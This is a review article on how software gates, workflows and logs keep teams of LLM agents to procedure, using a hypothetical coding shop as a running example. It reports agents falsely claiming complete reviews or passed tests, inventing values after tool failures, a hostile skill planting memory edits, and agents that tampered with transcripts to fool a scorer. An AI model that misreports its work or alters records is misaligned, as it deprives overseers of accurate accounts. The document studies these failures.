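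A refusal can also include the missing step. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), from the team that built the MANTRA tests, has a language model translate a manual into temporal logic. A program then works out, for each situation, which calls would make compliance impossible and which would bring an unfinished duty closer to completion. If an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the refusal cites the travel rule and supplies the missing call, `check_distance`, with both cities filled in. Up to a limit on the number of calls, MENTOR also refuses the call that ends the task while a duty remains open, which is about as close as a gate can come to forcing an action.

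The MENTOR guard raised the share of airline tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed in all five runs from 34% to 61%, and the share of retail tasks from 21% to 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less, from 55% to 64% on airline tasks and from 23% to 26% on retail tasks, both within the margin of error. On banking tasks from another team's benchmark, Llama 3.1, an old model, rose from 0% to 76%. MENTOR also outperformed three other guards, which Anand and colleagues attribute partly to agents repeating blocked calls when a guard gave them no direction.

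### Steps that come before any change

Some procedures go wrong long before a gate on changes would act. A telephone company's support agent, for example, has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try and check the outcome, and may never change anything in the company's systems. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, state the general condition. Let *D* be the set of all points at which an agent could first depart from the procedure, and *C* the set of those at which a checker runs beforehand. Even a perfect checker preserves the procedure in every run only if

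*C* = *D*

A gate on `merge` alone does not satisfy this for the shop's prompt, because it cannot detect when the coder starts before the plan is ready.

PolicyGuide turns a policy into a graph of steps. Each time the user writes, a second language model, the verifier, identifies how far the agent has got and sends it the next unmet step. The table shows how each part of PolicyGuide affects the share of tasks that a GPT-5.4 agent completed in all four runs, for tasks that require the agent to change something.

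| | Agent alone | Graph in the agent's prompt | Verifier with the ordinary policy text | Verifier with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 19% | 15% | 19% | 35% |
| Retail | 56% | 31% | 56% | 69% |
| Telecom | 5% | 5% | 5% | 68% |

Giving the agent the graph only as text did not help, and in retail it seems to have lowered performance. This is further evidence that a more formal specification isn't enough by itself. The agents needed something outside them to track their place in the graph. Across all tasks, including those the agent should refuse, the average rose from 42% to 62%, with most of the gain in telecom and almost none in retail.

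Kang and colleagues also measured the share of telecom runs that both reached the right result and followed the required order. It was 17.5% for the agent alone, 13.1% with an earlier guard that checked only changes, and 56.2% with PolicyGuide.

PolicyGuide steers agents toward the required steps more than it enforces them, because it intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each user message. An agent that immediately tries again gets through. The verifier is itself a language model, so it can also misjudge the conversation. It adds about $0.40 per conversation.

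### Moving the procedure into a program

Software that can check every step can also decide which step comes next, and Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that it should. Looping, branching and ordering have a correct outcome that a program produces every time, whereas a model samples each such decision from a probability distribution. For example, a model that controls the loop while summarising eight web pages may fetch one page twice or stop before the last. A three-line loop in a program fetches all eight and calls the model only to write the summaries. A stronger model makes fewer such mistakes, but they still compound over a long task.

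The shop's procedure would then be a program that calls the planner, then the coder, runs the tests, calls the reviewer, and either merges the code or returns to the coder. As in ChatDev, the program would set the order, so the prompts would need no rules about waiting. This also keeps prompts short, since each call passes only a summary to the next.

The evidence so far is limited. Qi and colleagues built an agent that operates a computer through its screen, with software enforcing the required steps. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 86.8% of its tasks within 15 steps, compared with 72.1% on the public leaderboard for the same model with up to 100 steps. The researchers did not test their agent with the model controlling the loop, so the improvement could come from other parts of the design.

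The usual objection to a fixed workflow is that it fails on cases its author did not foresee. For example, the shop's coder may discover that the discount code is fine and one of the 38 old tests is wrong. A program without a branch for this case would keep sending the work back to the coder. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge a similar limitation in their rules, which are fixed before a run and can't adapt when a result makes a later step pointless.

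Qi and colleagues reply that the program need not be rigid. It can have the model choose the next stage and branch on the answer, or let the model explore freely within a loop with a step limit. They concede that putting the model in charge may suit open-ended research. But whenever the model chooses the next stage, it is again making a control decision. The program can then guarantee that the tests run on the chosen route, but it can't guarantee that the model chose the right route.

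A gate restricts an agent less than a workflow does, because it forbids one step under certain conditions and leaves the other steps unrestricted. The shop would probably do better with a strict gate on merging and no fixed order for everything else, since few of its actions are hard to reverse.

### When the gate is wrong

All these methods need a condition that software can check. If a language model has to judge the condition instead, the gate enforces the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues observed this on PM-Bench, a test in which the agent must recognise from ordinary text that the moment for a planned action has come. With Qwen3.6-35B, a gate that relied on a model's judgement of this moment blocked about 22 choices per run, of which 17 were correct. The success rate was 55% with the gate, 63% with no help, and 72% when the agent was only shown the list of planned actions.

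Errors in translating the plan can also make the gate block legitimate steps. In the purchasing experiment, the agent's own model turned the written plan into the gate's list of steps and dependencies. Across ten sets of episodes, Qwen3-235B failed 68 times to carry out a step that was due. In 35 of these cases, the gate had refused a legitimate step because the translated plan wrongly marked it as blocked. The models got the original dependencies almost entirely right, but only 81–98% of those the user changed midway. A separate check of the translated plan flagged every affected episode, so the developer could have switched the gate off in those cases and relied on instructions.

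MENTOR's translation goes through several rounds of testing against example runs, but Anand and colleagues point out that passing these tests does not prove the rules match the manual. Compliance dropped when they used weaker models for the translation. People also make mistakes when translating rules into software, as the airline's baggage gate shows.

A gate with correct rules can still apply them to the wrong step. Zhang and colleagues used a model to match each request to a step in the plan. With reworded requests, the matching was still right 98% of the time, but success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%. Agents that had only the text did no worse than before.

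Finally, a gate may allow work that nobody requested. When a user requested a blocked step, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes carried out the missing earlier steps itself and then the requested one. The gate allowed each call because the steps were done in order. A stricter gate that allowed only the requested step stopped this and raised success from 88% to 96%. In the shop, a planner that cannot merge without an approval could similarly produce one itself, so the `approve` tool must be available only to the reviewer.

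### The twelve rules, sorted

In the table, "enforceable" means that ordinary software can determine whether the whole condition is met. For a partly enforceable rule, software can require the outward form, such as a filled-in field, but the substance still depends on the agent.

| Rule | Sorting | What software can do | What remains for the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Coder edits only `src/` | Enforceable | Block the coder's edits elsewhere, except for new lines in the log | Nothing |
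| 7. No approval before all tests | Enforceable | Run all the tests when the reviewer calls `approve` | Nothing |
| 8. No merge before approval | Enforceable | Look for an approval and a passing test run | Nothing |
| 9. Later changes cancel approval | Enforceable | Compare the approved version with the current one | Nothing |
| 11. Leave earlier log lines alone | Enforceable | Allow agents only to add lines | Nothing |
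| 1. Planner writes no code | Partly | Block the planner's edits to `src/` | Keeping finished code out of `plan.md` |
| 3. Reviewer does not repair | Partly | Block the reviewer's edits to `src/` | Reporting the faults it finds |
| 5. No coding before the plan | Partly | Require an example input and its expected output | Whether the plan is right |
| 6. No handoff before a run | Partly | Require a run after the last edit that reaches the changed lines | Choosing a sensible input |
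| 10. Log every action | Partly | Refuse the next call until a new line exists | Whether the line is true |
| 12. Complete handoff messages | Partly | Fill in the task and the changed files | Saying what is still unsettled |
| 4. Ask the agent responsible | Text only | Nothing beyond blocking some of the alternatives | Noticing that the work belongs to someone else, and asking |

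## Can the logs that agents are told to keep be trusted?

Even if software makes the shop's agents add a line to `log.md` after every action, the line may be false. Suppose the reviewer runs only its three new tests and writes `reviewer | ran all tests | 41 passed`. The recorded trace would show only one test command, with the output "3 passed".

### What a log and a trace can show

According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the harness in OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails, saves two trace entries for each tool call. The first has the tool's name, the inputs and an identifier. The second repeats the identifier and adds the output, the time and a mark if there was an error. A reader can use such a trace to establish which commands an agent ran, in what order and with what result.

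The trace is less useful for finding out why an agent acted as it did. If the coder considered accepting discount codes with a space after them and decided against it, the trace may contain no tool call that reflects this. An agent-written log can include such reasons, along with intentions and doubts. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) recommends that the harness save the model's reasoning and replies in the same file as the trace. The file then proves that the model wrote those words, but not that they are accurate. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. An agent's stated reasons are still useful to a colleague who takes over the work, but they are weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

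### How much a closing report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's work appears in its final message. They used 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects, mostly with Claude Code. A small language model picked out each step in the agent's stated plan and each claim in its final message. Software then sorted the steps, claims and tool calls into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running a command.

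Let *L* be the list of recorded tool calls, |*L*| its length and *R* the report. Omission is the share of tool calls that no claim in the report refers to:

Om(*L*, *R*) = 1 − (number of calls in *L* that a claim in *R* refers to) / |*L*|

The mean was 0.906 over the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a trace, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven. In a second test, a language model read only the report and tried to reconstruct the list of action types. It scored 0.202 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The researchers describe this as recovering about a fifth of the log.

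Both results mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. Each claim could count for only one action, even a claim like "I updated all the handlers" that covered several. Four claims could therefore account for at most 4 of 59 actions, or 7%. Report length also limits the reconstruction score, an F1 score that combines how much of the log the model recovered with how much of its answer was right. Four correct entries for a log of 59 give 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, and the median score was 0.14.

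A closing report is supposed to be short, and these agents had no general order like the shop's rule 10, which requires logging every action. The study therefore shows how little a developer learns from reading only the summary, but it is weak evidence of how well an agent would keep a full log. A thin report was also a weak warning sign, since omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

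### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

The same study asks whether agents describe what they did or what they had meant to do. It compares sequences by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that occurs in both in the same order, even if other steps come between. If *P* is the plan, divergence measures how far the agent departed from it:

Div(*P*, *L*) = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

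"Repair" measures whether the report is closer to the plan than to the recorded actions:

Rep = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

Suppose the shop's coder leaves these three records:

| Record | Steps |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, edit, test |
| Trace | read, edit, edit |
| Report | read, edit, test |

Two of the three planned steps occur in the trace, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The report shares three steps with the plan and two with the trace, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = +1/3. Repair is positive because the coder claims to have run a test that it did not run. Omission is also 1/3, because the report leaves out the second edit.

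Median repair was exactly zero across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, and 38.7% of sessions had a positive value. Repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports match the work when agents keep to their plans, but drift back towards the plan when agents depart from it.

Part of this pattern is built into the formulas. If the trace contains the whole plan in order, then any steps the report shares with the plan also occur in the trace, and repair can't be above zero. More generally,

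Rep ≤ Div × |*P*| / |*R*|

so the highest possible repair rises with divergence. Some of the correlation would probably appear whatever the agents wrote. Positive repair also doesn't prove that a claim is false. If the coder had tested first, then read and edited, and reported the same three steps in the planned order, repair would again be +1/3, although it had done everything it reported.

The researchers tried to count false claims directly by having a language model decide whether the trace supported each claim. A human coder also checked 99 of the claims and found support for 36, while the model found support for 66. The two agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance, so the researchers draw no conclusions from the model's count. Some individual reports still clearly lacked support in the trace. One agent reported "All tests pass" after it had only searched the text of the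 test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the trace contains no push command.

### Claims of work that never happened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested such claims more reliably. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job's files fit in every model's context window, and the prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped the review. A program searched the trace and counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to that file had reached the model. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of opened files.

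The table gives shares of runs for five of the models and for all 12 together.

| Model | Opened every file | Missed files and admitted it | Missed files and did not mention it | Missed files but claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
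| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have covered everything or failed to disclose the gap. Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and opened every file in 366. Even if they claimed a complete review in all 366, at most 47% of such claims were true. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

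These rates would probably be much lower on a job as small as the discount repair. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to require thorough reading, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They suggest that training may reward a report that looks complete, whether or not the work is complete, but they did not test this.

Dividing the work among agents did not solve the problem. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the lead agent's report was misleading in 83–100% of runs, depending on the model, and the Claude models' reports were misleading more often than without subagents. A lead agent may not know what a subagent skipped. In a document that Smyth and colleagues cite, Anthropic acknowledges that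 Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

The measured rate of false claims depends on how a study defines them. *MCAIR* (2026) counts a report as unfaithful only if the agent failed at the task and reported success. If a coding agent's edit works, the agent could claim a test it never ran and its report would still count as faithful. Smyth and colleagues check only whether the agent did the work it reported, which is the better measure for a log.

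No published experiment seems to have ordered agents to log every action and then checked each line against the trace. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) comes closest. It tested whether six older models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, followed instructions about how to work. They complied 97% of the time on tasks that involved an audit trail, but never when told to open files one at a time. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it would open them one at a time and then did not. Agents may therefore keep a log when told to, but the entries could still be false.

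A careful reader can detect some such failures from the agent's text alone. For example, they would notice if the reviewer logged 52 passing tests in a shop that has only 41. Shin argues from the data processing inequality that no reader can detect them this way, but the inequality only limits what the text can reveal and doesn't imply that it reveals nothing. Plausible false entries, however, contain no visible error. Nine people who read only the agents' text failed to recognise any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied.

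Better wording can prevent some false entries. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a tool failed, agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10–25% of cases. Adding one sentence that gave agents a way to report the failure cut this rate to about a tenth. Rule 10 could similarly list `not run` and `failed` as acceptable results. This would add only a few words to the prompt, though an agent that skipped a test to save time might still log it as passed.

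### Notes that other agents rely on

The shop's log is useful even if nobody audits it, because the file remains available to the whole team after an agent's context window fills up or disappears. After a compaction, the planner can read the log to see what the coder has tried, and the coder can avoid repeating a failed repair. The agent in Zhang and colleagues' purchasing experiment also seemed to benefit from keeping its own status list.

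This also makes a false entry more harmful. The planner reads the reviewer's entry, "41 passed", and merges the code. When customers report a fault the next day, the coder may read the same line and look for the cause everywhere except in the code those tests cover. By then the team treats the reviewer's claim as fact, and nothing in the file distinguishes it from a checked result.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that never verified a flight booking but entered two flights in the user's calendar as "confirmed". The entry would look like independent confirmation to a person or agent who checked the calendar later. In another run, an agent wrote to a new employee that the staff handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment. The employee would notice the missing handbook at once, whereas the calendar error might go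 unnoticed until the day of the flight.

Someone can also plant a false note. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) scanned OpenClaw and found a skill (a package of instructions that users can add) containing an instruction to edit `MEMORY.md`. The agent reads this file in later sessions, so a hostile skill could keep influencing it long after the original conversation ended.

Agents can rely on shared notes more safely if each claim points to its evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software could flag any claimed result that no action in the trace verified. In the shop, each log line could include the identifier of the tool call it describes. The harness would copy the result from the trace, and the agent would write only the reason.

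### Measuring the quality of a record

Nian and colleagues list five questions that an auditor has to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They propose two measures for the first question. Let *S* be the set of actions that matter and *S*ᵣ those of them that appear in the record. Coverage is

|*S*ᵣ| / |*S*|

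and fidelity is the average, over the actions in *S*ᵣ, of

(needed details that the record keeps) / (needed details)

In the discount repair, four actions might matter: the coder's edit, the coder's trial run, the reviewer's test run and the planner's merge. If the log omits the trial run, coverage is 3/4. Suppose an auditor needs to know who acted, what they did, what inputs they used and what resulted. Rule 10 requires all of these except the inputs, so fidelity is also 3/4.

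One missing detail can make a rule impossible to check. If the coder's line reads `coder | edited a file | done`, a reader can't tell from the log whether the file was in `src/`, as rule 2 requires, and more lines without file names wouldn't help. Nian and colleagues treat such a rule as undecidable from the record, rather than as kept or broken.

Coverage is closely related to omission, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use the term, since a report that mentions 9% of an agent's actions covers 9% of them and omits the other 91%. Both are measured from actions that took place, so an invented entry doesn't affect either. A log could have perfect coverage and fidelity and still include a test run that never happened. To find it, an auditor has to check each log entry against the trace.

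Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection for records. A record may have no protection, or it may allow only additions, which is what rule 11 prescribes in words. In a hash-chained record, each entry depends on a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. At the highest level, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the entries without trusting the original system. Their tool, Aegis, checks each tool call and writes a signed and chained record of it. This adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to reply. However, all their evidence comes from tools they built, and they have not yet audited a complete system this way.

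None of these protections makes a record true or complete. A signature on the reviewer's false line would prove only that nobody had altered the line after it was signed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) adds that a signed log can't show an event that nobody recorded.

### When the harness gets the record wrong

The harness that keeps the trace can also have faults. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, published in October 2026, examined 944 problem reports from 21 open-source projects. In one report, AutoGen, a framework for teams of agents, had saved messages from the agent that represents the user as if the assistant had written them. A similar fault in the shop could make the trace show the coder approving its own work.

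Only six of the 944 reports concerned wrong role labels, but other faults can also distort a record. Users of a project called Adk-python, for example, reported that it mixed up the order of events when agents ran in parallel and lost some agents' contributions when it combined their updates. Problems with memory and stored state made up 14.7% of the reports. These figures cover only what people reported, so they don't show how often a given harness fails. A wrong label in a saved history is also easy to miss if the agents still finish the job.

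*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found missing log entries by keeping a second record outside the harness. SWE-agent, one of the five harnesses tested, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent refused them and asked for a single call, but it saved neither the model's message nor its own refusal. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 records from one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Because the harness had refused these calls, the records mostly omitted attempts rather than actions that took effect, but an auditor would still need those attempts to know whether the planner had tried to merge without approval. Across all five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent.

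Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. When Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. They also made a harness omit or invent entries while writing a hash-chained record, and the chain passed its own check all 28 times.

Every harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so their remedy is to have a separate program record what passes at these two points. The harness left out anything that appears only in the separate program's record, and added anything that appears only in its own. On one set of runs, for which the researchers had fixed their rules in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

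Agents may also try to tamper with a trace. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Smyth and colleagues, some of the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tested ways to alter them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

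The shop's developer should therefore keep the trace where the agents can't write to it. A small shop may not need a full second record, but the model provider may already have part of one. In Dai and colleagues' test, the provider's stored copy of every call matched their outside record exactly. Such a copy would show whether the reviewer's model had asked to run the tests, but only a record from the shop's own computer could independently show what happened when they ran.

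## Does a more detailed specification repair failures between agents?

Even if the shop's trace is complete and its log is accurate, the team may merge a bad change because two agents misunderstood each other. The developer's natural response is to write a longer, more exact prompt. That should help if an agent lacked an instruction, but it may not if the agent lacked a fact that only a teammate knew.

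### Clearer assignments in a research system

The best-known argument for detailed specifications is Anthropic's June 2025 account of its research system. After subagents repeated each other's searches on the semiconductor shortage, Anthropic concluded that the lead agent must give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. An invented assignment of this kind might read: "Find out which chips were scarce in 2025. Use company filings. Return a table with a source for each row. Another agent is covering the car-chip crisis of 2021."

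Anthropic also wrote the expected effort into its prompts, because early lead agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. The suggested effort is now one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Human testers also noticed that agents tended to choose pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers, and adding advice about source quality to the prompts helped.

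Anthropic reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. The test compared a team with one agent, so it doesn't show how much detailed assignments contributed. Much of the gain may come from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. All these figures come from Anthropic and describe its own product.

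The explanation for the duplicated searches is convincing even without a measurement. Subagents in this system could not coordinate while they worked, so an agent told only to research the shortage had no way to learn what the others were doing. Stating the boundaries of its task gave it that information. But Anthropic describes its approach as teaching good heuristics rather than imposing rigid rules, so its experience supports telling agents more about the task and gives little support for adding prohibitions. Anthropic also considered most programming a poor fit for teams at the time, because it has fewer parts that agents can do in parallel.

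### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri and colleagues started from failures instead. Six experts read 150 transcripts from five systems, with an average length of more than 15,000 lines. They had no list of failures drawn up in advance, and labelled what they saw until they found nothing new in further transcripts. Three annotators then tested the resulting definitions on 15 of the transcripts, five at a time, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after each round.

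They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators reached 0.88 in the final rounds, which is high, though by then they had rewritten the definitions together.

OpenAI's o1 model labelled all 1,642 transcripts. In a test, it agreed with 94% of the experts' labels, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, which is high because most failures are absent from most transcripts. The model found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had marked 83% of the failures it reported.

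The table gives each kind's share of all failures, with invented examples.

| Group | Failure | Share | How it might look in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task | 11.8% | The coder makes unknown codes valid too. |
| System design | Disobeying a role | 1.5% | The reviewer repairs the code. |
| System design | Repeating steps | 15.7% | The planner searches the same folder four times. |
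| System design | Losing the conversation's history | 2.8% | The coder retries a repair that has already failed. |
| System design | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% | The reviewer keeps testing after everything has passed. |
| Between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | The planner begins a new plan during the review. |
| Between agents | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | The coder guesses what an unclear plan means. |
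| Between agents | Drifting off the task | 7.4% | The coder redesigns the checkout page. |
| Between agents | Withholding information | 0.85% | The coder knows that the test data are out of date and doesn't mention it. |
| Between agents | Ignoring another agent | 1.9% | The coder hands over again without reading the fault report. |
| Between agents | Reasoning one thing and doing another | 13.2% | The reviewer decides that a test is missing and approves anyway. |
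| Verification | Ending too early | 6.2% | The planner tells the user that the code works before merging. |
| Verification | Checking too little | 8.2% | The reviewer runs only the three new tests. |
| Verification | Checking wrongly | 9.1% | A test expects the wrong price. |

These shares come from the October 2025 version, in which the three groups account for about 44%, 32% and 24% of failures. Earlier versions give different shares, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes 42%, 37% and 21% from one based on just over 200 transcripts.

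Only about 13% of the failures are cases of an agent disobeying the task or its role. Better prompts might prevent more than that, because a prompt can also state when to stop or what to check. The labels describe visible failures rather than their causes. Cemri and colleagues point out that the same information can be missing because an agent withheld it, a teammate ignored it, or the harness lost it.

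How a team is arranged can matter more than which model it uses. The next table shows the number of runs, out of 100, in which o1 found each failure. In these runs, ChatDev and MetaGPT wrote programs with the same two open models.

| Failure | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | ChatDev, CodeLlama 7B | MetaGPT, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying a role | 4 | 1 | 45 | 12 |
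| Not knowing when to stop | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Ending too early | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| Checking too little | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |

On Qwen, ChatDev's agents almost always failed to recognise when they had finished. MetaGPT's agents rarely had this problem, but they often stopped too soon. A better model made almost no difference to ChatDev's problem with stopping, but it greatly reduced role disobedience with no change to the prompts. None of the models in the collection is newer than early 2025, so the shares of each kind of failure are a poor guide to how a team on current models would fail.

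### Two repairs to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues also tried to prevent some of these failures, first by rewriting ChatDev's role prompts. The original prompts mostly describe abilities, such as "You can help programmers to assess source codes" for the reviewer. The new ones state each agent's responsibilities and whom it reports to. They tell the test engineer to check edge cases beyond the superficial ones, and they give the chief executive the authority to end conversations, which the product officer had been ending too early.

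The other repair changed the order of work in ChatDev, which normally goes through its phases once. In the modified version, the agents return to earlier phases until the chief technology officer confirms that they have dealt with every review, or until they reach a repetition limit.

The researchers tried comparable changes on a team that solves school mathematics problems, built with the agent framework AG2. The better prompt asks for a step-by-step check before the final answer, and the new arrangement divides the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

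| | ChatDev, 32 programs | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 on GPT-4 | AG2 on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Better prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New arrangement | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

Cemri and colleagues emphasise the gains on the 32 programs, which were 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points. These amount to three and five more working programs, and 19 of the 32 still failed after the more successful repair. Chance could explain either gain. Even if the new arrangement fixed five programs and broke none, five changes in the same direction would occur by chance one time in sixteen.

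It is also unclear what produced the larger gain. The paper's main text attributes it to an added check of the program against the task's high-level goals, but the appendix describes a new arrangement of the agents.

The AG2 results are more reliable because the researchers repeated each experiment six times. On GPT-4, the better prompt raised accuracy by 5 points, and the new arrangement made no significant difference (*p* = 0.4). On GPT-4o, both helped about equally. But the prompt mainly asks an agent to check its own arithmetic, so these results are weak evidence that wording can repair failures between agents.

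In another case, clearer wording did not help. A user asked ChatDev for a version of Wordle, a game in which players guess a new five-letter word each day, and the game it produced chose words from a short fixed list. When a more explicit request ruled out a fixed word bank and required a random new word every day, ChatDev again produced a fixed list, along with new errors. Cemri and colleagues infer that the failure comes from how the team of agents interprets requests.

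That may be right, but a single example can't establish it. The second request was also harder than it looks, because a program without a stored list has to get its words from somewhere else, such as an online service. And the change clarified the user's request rather than the agents' roles. The reviewer's prompt could have required the reviewer to compare the finished program with each sentence of the request, which would have been closer to the repair that later gave the larger gain.

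### When every agent obeys

A team can fail even if each agent follows its prompt perfectly. Suppose the shop sells gift cards, and the developer told the planner that gift card codes are case-sensitive, so `aB3k` and `AB3K` belong to different customers. The program compares gift card codes and discount codes with the same function, but the planner has no information about this. The coder has the source files, which show the shared function, but was never told that case matters for gift cards.

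The planner asks for a comparison that ignores case, and the coder writes one. The reviewer tests the three cases in the plan and runs the 38 old tests, none of which involves two gift cards whose codes differ only in case. All 41 tests pass, and the planner merges the change. One customer can now spend another's gift card, even though the agents followed all twelve rules. Rule 12 requires the agents to mention anything unsettled in each handoff, but none of them had reason to think anything was unsettled.

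A rule requiring the coder to name every feature affected by a change would have caught this, since the planner would have read "gift cards", but the developer would probably think of it only afterwards. A general instruction to share everything relevant is less useful, because an agent can't easily judge what is relevant to a teammate without knowing what the teammate already knows. If each agent passed on everything, the team would lose the benefit of separate context windows.

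Experiments suggest that agents handle divided information badly. According to *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning* (Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir, 2026), groups tested on HiddenBench reason much worse when the evidence is spread among them. The agents concentrate on what they all know and neglect what only one knows, much like the small Llama agents that shared ten facts in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment.

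The transcripts that Cemri and colleagues collected contain similar cases. In one, a supervisor repeatedly failed to log in to a service because an agent responsible for phone functions did not mention the required username format. The researchers had instructed agents of this kind to ask the supervisor whenever they needed clarification, but here the supervisor needed it and didn't ask either.

Another case comes from HyperAgent, a software repair system in which a planner directs a navigator, an editor and an executor. The executor labelled its output as only an example, but the planner treated the test as run and passed. The planner's messages follow a set format, with one field for background and one for the request, but neither field records whether a result came from a real run.

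In the same HyperAgent job, the navigator, which is supposed to find the relevant code, also worked out a possible solution but did not share it. The researchers labelled this as both disobeying a role and withholding information. A stricter role prompt might have prevented the first fault by stopping the navigator from considering solutions, but the planner would have been no better informed.

Cemri and colleagues think standard message formats will often be insufficient for such failures, because agents also need to recognise what their teammates don't know. They suggest training models to do this but did not test it. Withholding information accounts for less than 1% of the failures they counted. This may be an underestimate, because an annotator can recognise withholding only if the transcript shows that an agent had the information. The gift card mistake would probably count as checking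 too little instead.

### Debates that don't correct a mistake

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a larger and more recent study, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had agents answer the same question and revise their answers after reading each other's. They ran 7,300 such tasks in medicine, finance, programming, ethics and other fields, and analysed 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. The agents ran on open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters.

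In 94.9% of these debates, the agents failed to recover from a mistake, but that is true almost by definition of any debate that contains a mistake and ends with a wrong answer. A more useful comparison is with 500 successful debates, in which a model labelled the errors without being told the outcome.

| Error | Share of successful debates | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
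| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Individual mistakes were equally common in both groups, and 91% of the successful debates contained at least one error. The second round was often the turning point. Once the agents had read each other's answers, they made fewer reasoning errors but agreed prematurely more often. After agreeing too early, a team was 1.6 times as likely as usual to ignore a later correction and 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result.

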